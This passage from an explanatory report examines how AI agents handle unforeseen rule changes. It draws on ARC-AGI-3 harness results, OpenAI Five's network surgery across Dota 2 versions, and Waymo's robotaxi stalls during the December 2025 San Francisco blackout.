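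That 38.3% can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, because the public games are easier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also describes a dispute over whether Sol's official test used an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that settings available to every customer are fair as long as testers report them. He still rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

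Astra scored much higher when it could remember its earlier reasoning. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium upwards. More thinking on each turn could partly make up for the lost reasoning, but it made little difference when Astra could build on its earlier conclusions. Smaller agents with memory had already shown this kind of in-context adaptation, but a language model can keep its conclusions about the rules as sentences or code.

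A harness can also contain so much human strategy that part of the score is due to the harness rather than the model. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but it scored 0% on another game, BP35, with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three used to build the harness, so it transferred almost perfectly to one unfamiliar game and failed completely on another. The foundation takes this as clear evidence that gains on games the designers have seen do not carry over to unseen ones, but the two scores instead suggest that success on a few new games is a poor guide to performance on the next one.

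### Writing the rules down

The most successful approaches have the model state the rules explicitly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that works roughly as follows:

1. The model decides which cells form objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how those objects change after each action.
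3. It runs the program on the moves it has already made and corrects any wrong predictions.
4. It uses the program to plan a series of actions that should reach the presumed goal.
5. It carries out the plan, and revises both the program and the plan when the game does something else.

The same model can play very differently with and without this procedure. The table gives three results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games.

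| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old material summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

Schema's score is somewhat flattering. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. They also reported the score themselves, on games that anyone can study in advance. The model's weights were identical in all three cases, though, so the differences come entirely from how the harness used the model.

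Other systems follow a similar method. According to *Memento 3* (2026), OPINE-World keeps hypotheses in ordinary language, turns them into a program about objects, and accepts the program only if it reproduces every recorded move exactly. Another system, baseline1, simplifies and checks a Python model of the game before planning with it. Tycho tries to falsify its program before relying on it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it with a self-reported score of 100% on the public games.

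Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, applied the idea in the offline competition with an open-source model of 176 billion parameters. The agent tests its ideas with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which it can still read after its working memory fills up and restarts. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. It was not trained on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context and files. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than to any one component.

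GPT-6 Astra did something similar without a harness that prompted it to. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning. These observations come from what Astra wrote while playing, so they don't prove that the written rules caused its success, although the Schema results make that plausible.

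The two-key door shows what such an agent can do that a one-try policy can't. Suppose it brings the matching key and the door stays shut. It might consider three explanations: the lock jams at random, the door wants a different key, or it wants two keys. Pushing again tests the first, bringing another key alone tests the second, and bringing both tests the third. If N explanations are possible and each test can only succeed or fail, the agent may need at least

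$$\log_2 N$$

tests to find the right one, so eight explanations take at least three tests. An agent that chooses tests well can get close to this minimum, and the scoring rewards it for doing so.

WorldCloner also corrected its rules quickly, but then had to retrain a separate network to act on them. Schema avoids retraining by planning directly with the corrected program. An agent can still test only the rules it proposes, and the language model's broad knowledge probably helps most in proposing them.

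Earlier programs had less knowledge and did much worse, though they were tested on different games, so the comparison is rough. In a 2025 preview competition, the winner scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had visited and scored 6.71%. Both mainly explored as much as they could to find a winning state, and neither needed a theory of what the game was about.

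### What did the models train on?

The fourth grade of test, a new axis, varies something the training generator held fixed. Developers of commercial language models keep most of that information private, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether a hidden game tested Astra on a new axis, a new combination or a slight variation on something it had practised thousands of times.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' training had weakened its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles instead of games. A laboratory can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times covers the possible puzzles so densely that a model hardly needs to adapt to a new one. As evidence, the foundation quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's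 colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours.

Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3 between March and September. If it did, the high scores would still show that training on enough generated games can prepare an agent for hand-made games that its generator did not contain. If it did not, the models acquired the ability from more general training rather than from training on rule variants. In both cases, the models coped with rules that no designer had listed for them, which counts against the claim that such rules must defeat a trained agent.

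Experiments on smaller models give some idea of which training helps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning in some domains and tested them in others. Agents tended to do better in the other domains when their training environments gave them more information to process at each step or required more planning. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents for a simulated science laboratory better than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look more like the laboratory.

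The same study improved transfer by adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to what the agent saw, without changing the task. Like the random torques used for robots, this is a generic disturbance that doesn't require designers to predict what the new domain will contain. Having the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other domains. Preliminary training on worked examples protected skills that the examples covered, but weakened transfer to domains they left out. None of these experiments required agents to discover that a familiar rule had changed, but the results suggest that designers may gain more from choosing a game that demands more of the agent than from adding variants of an easy one.

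The number of environments matters too. *RLVE* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 400 environments, each a program that generates problems, checks the answers and makes the problems harder as the model improves. The model's average on six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. This is good evidence that training on many environments can be a better use of computing than more practice on the same material. But the gain is modest, and the model was given each problem's rules, so it did not have to discover them by acting.

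### A new game is easier than a changed rule

The ARC-AGI-3 games vary widely in their rules, but they all use the same grid, colours and small set of controls. Each has an easy first level, mechanics built from the same basic concepts and a solution that people can find in about 20 minutes. A player who knows this can rule out many explanations before making a move. By contrast, an underwater vehicle in strange currents, like the one in Langley's example, may face a problem that has no solution.

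The scoring also counts only actions, leaving out thinking time and money, which would matter in other settings. A model can think for any length of time before it acts. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 to achieve, or about $340 per game if it played each of the 55 hidden games once. Mistakes also do little harm, because a player can often undo a move or restart a level. A robot that has to respond within a fraction of a second, or that could break something while testing a hypothesis, could not use the same procedure without changes.

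A player of a new game knows that the rules are unknown, which is the biggest difference from an open-world rule change. The player has no old habit to abandon and no reason to trust its first guess, whereas after a rule change an agent's own experience supports the wrong rule. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests how a player handles this, because a mechanic introduced in a later level can show that an earlier theory was incomplete. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists recovering from wrong assumptions among the things a player must do. But the later levels are designed to build on what the player has learned, and the player has good reason to expect something new in them.

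A real change could cause particular trouble for systems that check their programs against every recorded move. Suppose the record shows that using the matching key in state s opened the door, and after the change the same action in the same state leaves it shut. A program that predicts the result from the state and action alone would need

$$f(s, \text{use key}) = \text{open} \quad\text{and}\quad f(s, \text{use key}) = \text{shut}$$

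No such program exists. The system would have to discard the older records or assume that something hidden has changed, such as the date or a setting inside the lock. The contradiction at least makes the change easy to notice if the agent tries the altered action. But an agent whose program makes it avoid lava might, like DreamerV2, never step into it.

Better memory could even make the first attempts after a change worse, as outdated information apparently did for OpenAI's robot hand. A language-model agent with a file of confirmed rules might likewise keep applying them, or spend many actions looking for an error in its own actions. But it can also read the file, see which observations support each rule, and decide that a rule no longer holds. A network that stores its conclusions as unlabelled numbers cannot do this directly.

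Researchers could measure this by swapping the effects of two keys after agents finish the third level of a game, and warning only half of them. Both groups would have to learn the same new controls, so the difference in their action counts would be the number of extra actions needed to notice the change. If a level normally took 20 actions and the unwarned agents needed 10 more, their score for it would fall from 100% to 44%. The command-line tests by Singh and colleagues, which break an assumption behind an earlier success, are closer to this case than ARC-AGI-3 is.

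## What rule changes do deployed systems meet, and what is done about them?

In the tests described so far, researchers decided which rule would change and when, but developers of deployed systems don't control these changes. Two cases are well documented. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had to adapt as the publisher kept revising the game. Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers in San Francisco in December 2025 when nearly a third of the city lost power.

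### A game that kept changing

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Every player controls a "hero" with its own abilities. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a network with memory by having it play against itself and its older versions. In April 2019 the network beat the world champions by two games to nil.

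Training randomized several features of the game. Heroes started with more or less gold, armour and speed than usual, and each team was drawn at random from 17 heroes. The program also varied the items heroes bought. It set the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, anywhere between zero and its normal value, so that weak early agents could discover that killing it is worthwhile. Berner and colleagues wanted this variety partly to help the agent explore and partly to prepare it for the many strategies people use.

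The game's publisher, Valve, changed parts of the game that training had not varied. OpenAI moved the agent to three major new versions during ten months of training, and each brought new items and abilities. The December 2018 version also gave heroes an extra item slot and altered the map. Training had varied heroes' starting armour but not their number of item slots. The new versions also added actions and observations, so the old network's inputs and outputs no longer matched the game.

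OpenAI's solution was "surgery", which converts a trained network into one that fits the new game and plays as well as before. Suppose a layer of the old network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W. If the new version adds inputs x_new, surgery adds a weight of zero for each of them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x_{\text{new}} \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The weights on the new inputs start at zero, so the network ignores them at first and its play does not change. Further training moves the weights away from zero if the inputs are useful. In the grid world, designers could add an input for the number of keys a door needs. A one-try policy would still be a one-try policy after surgery, but it could now learn to fetch a second key when the number is two. Surgery preserves what the agent knew under the old rules, but the agent still has to learn the new rule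 by playing under it.

OpenAI could introduce a new rule into all training games at once, or gradually raise the share of games that used it from 0% to 100%. Switching immediately to a new version of Dota 2 was fairly stable, because the old policy played well enough to adapt smoothly. This is some evidence that a broadly trained agent can cope with changes nobody listed in advance, though Berner and colleagues don't report how much skill it lost at first.

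A change that OpenAI made itself went worse. A script had been deciding when to "buy back" a dead hero, which returns it to the game for a fee. When the researchers handed this decision to the agent all at once, it made poor choices. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buybacks, and its overall skill dropped significantly. The researchers avoided this by introducing the action gradually.

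### What surgery cost

By the championship match, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ operations per second. OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training Rerun took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, and it won over 98% of its games against the original agent.

So the agent that was trained through the changes took five times as much training as Rerun and ended up weaker. But Rerun could start only after the game version, the network design and the training code were settled, and OpenAI had worked out much of that during the first run. Berner and colleagues calculate that starting again after each of about 20 major changes, at two months each, would have taken 40 months instead of the 10 it took with surgery, although they concede that they would have made fewer changes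 in that case.

OpenAI made most of those changes itself. Only three of the 15 entries in its list of successful surgeries and major changes are new versions of Dota 2. (Similarly, the designers of OpenAI's robot hand probably spoiled an earlier policy with their own adjustments.) Starting again for Valve's versions alone would have taken about six months and 450 petaflop/s-days, which OpenAI might have been able to spare. But it adopted the last update eight days before the match, too late for a two-month training run.

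Many attempts at surgery also failed, and the method could not easily remove parts of a network, so the agent kept receiving some obsolete inputs with their values frozen. Berner and colleagues also limited the agent to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

Opponents are another source of change, since they can look for strategies that the agent handles badly. To test this, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or about 99.0% excluding the many games that people abandoned. Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. Every team played by the same rules and could win only by combining moves that the game already allowed.

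### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Mobile phone networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. A car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for an answer. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says these checks date from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

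In the filing's timeline, lights began to fail by noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and cars began to wait at dark junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A simple model of a queue shows why the trouble could start so suddenly. If a requests arrive each minute and the remote staff can answer s, then the backlog after t minutes is

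$$B = (a - s)\,t \quad \text{when } a > s$$

Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. If 8 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, so after half an hour it holds 60 cars and the last one will wait six minutes. The wait grows even though the cars are following the same rule as before and the condition of the lights hasn't changed.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

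*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the stops affected other people. The agency identified 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to spend time moving another. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Like the confirmation requests, the hotline was limited by the number of people available to answer.

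Waymo called the event a novel challenge. The city replied that everyone knows large power cuts and earthquakes will happen, and asked the state to require more extensive emergency plans for larger fleets. They are partly talking about different things. A large power cut in San Francisco is easy to foresee, but it is harder to foresee that a precaution that makes each car safer will block streets when enough cars take it at once. Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem.

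### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, so that staff can step in sooner. Staff can also mark a region as being in a blackout, and cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. The second change resembles Irpan and Song's proposed remedy for a hidden parameter, which was to show it to the agent. When the whole region is known to have lost power, a dark light is less likely to be a local fault or a detection error, so the car has less need for confirmation.

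Both changes are specific to dark traffic lights. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on July 4, 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. An alert that counts requests about dark lights would not have caught the gridlock. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor then asked for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies in general.

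### Declaring the conditions in advance

Regulators deal with conditions that a vehicle may not be ready for by limiting it to an operational design domain declared by the company. This domain is the set of conditions in which the vehicle may drive, such as an area on a map and certain types of road. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approves the domain and publishes a description of it. A company applying to carry passengers in driverless cars must also give the utilities commission a statement and map of the approved domain.

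An operational design domain is a list of axes and values, like the settings of a generator. A designer who randomizes training hopes that the policy will also work outside the list, whereas a vehicle with a declared domain is not allowed to operate outside it. OpenAI did something similar when it limited Dota 2 to 17 heroes, since its opponents had to accept the same limit.

This avoids having to predict every change, provided that the vehicle can recognise the edge of its domain and stay inside. A car can stay off freeways, but it cannot avoid a blackout that starts while it is on the road. The San Francisco outage happened inside the area where Waymo already had permission to drive. Stopping is also not always a safe response to leaving the domain. *Learning When to Stop* treats stopping as a way to limit losses in an unfamiliar environment, but a stopped car delayed the ambulance in San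 Francisco.

Domains also change, and companies and regulators must decide how much new evidence each change requires. The commission asked whether a company should have to file a new 30-day attestation when it changes its domain in a way that affects passenger safety, for example by adding freeways. The original requirement was meant to ensure that a fleet gained experience on California's roads before it carried passengers. Waymo opposed extending it, arguing that a company already operating has shown that it has this experience. But experience on city streets may be weak evidence of how the cars will perform on a type of road they have not used.

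Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California freeways on November 11, 2026, after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. The company then stopped using freeways in every city. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

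Construction zones were already a known problem by then. In June, a recall had covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Designers can therefore identify an axis of variation and still fail to make the vehicle handle it.

### Simulating events that have not happened

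A company can also add imagined events to its list. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates driving scenes as its cars' cameras and laser scanners would record them. By then, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver and billions more in simulation. Most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own recordings. The new model builds on Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so the Waymo model can produce situations that no Waymo car has met.

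Engineers control it in several ways. They can change what the car does in a recorded drive, for instance to see what would have happened if the car had not yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

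Engineers can therefore use the model to replay and alter some events that have already happened, and to simulate others in advance if somebody thinks to request them. It makes rare scenes easy to produce. The announcement gives no figures for how much the cars improve as a result, and the controls it describes all concern what a single car senses and does. Engineers could use them to turn off every light in a street, but to reproduce the failure of December 2025 they would also need to simulate hundreds of other cars and the people answering those cars' requests.

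Real floods later offered a comparison with the flooded cul-de-sac. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Refusing to enter deep water may well be the right decision for each car, but as in the power cut, the stopped cars held up the traffic around them.

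### Where the changes came from

The table sorts these changes by origin and by the grades of test used earlier. Waymo has not published everything it trained and tested its cars on, so their grades are inferences from what Waymo says the cars could already do.

| Change | Origin | Relation to what designers had covered |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slot and altered map in Dota 2 | Rule-maker | New axis |
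| Ban on freeway driving | Rule-maker | Within the range, since cars in some cities already worked without freeways |
| One dark traffic light | Failure of infrastructure | Within the range |
| Many cars asking for confirmation at once | Failure of infrastructure | Beyond the range for the remote staff, and a new axis for any test of a single car |
| Lights, phones and Waymo's own power failing together | Failure of infrastructure | New combination |
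| Traffic after the July 4 fireworks | Other people | Probably beyond the range, combined with low batteries |
| Public opponents looking for weaknesses in OpenAI Five | Other people | Probably new combinations of familiar moves |

Changes made by rule-makers were the easiest to deal with, even when they added a new axis, because rule-makers announce them. OpenAI knew a new version had arrived and could adapt the network before the next match. Nobody announced the power cut, and Waymo's cars had to keep driving while its staff worked out what was going wrong. Several of the unannounced changes involved familiar things in unusual amounts or combinations. Designers could have described these in advance using features they already knew about, if they had considered the whole fleet as well as the single car.

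These cases cannot show how often each kind of change occurs, because companies and cities report incidents selectively. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo cited trade secrets and declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later. Waymo also knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four and believed that its busy staff had left many incidents unrecorded. OpenAI's list of surgeries leaves out the ones that failed. News reports have the opposite bias, since they rarely cover cars that cross a dark junction without trouble. The incidents do show that unlisted changes reach deployed systems, including ones with very wide training.

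In both cases, people did most of the work of noticing the change and repairing the system. OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the network for each new version and watched its skill rating as they introduced new rules. If the rating fell, they went back and introduced the rules more slowly. Waymo's staff suspended the service and wrote the update. In Langley's proposal for open-world learning, the agent itself does the monitoring, diagnosis and repair. Waymo's alert for dark traffic lights automates a small part of the monitoring, but people still have to decide how to respond to it.
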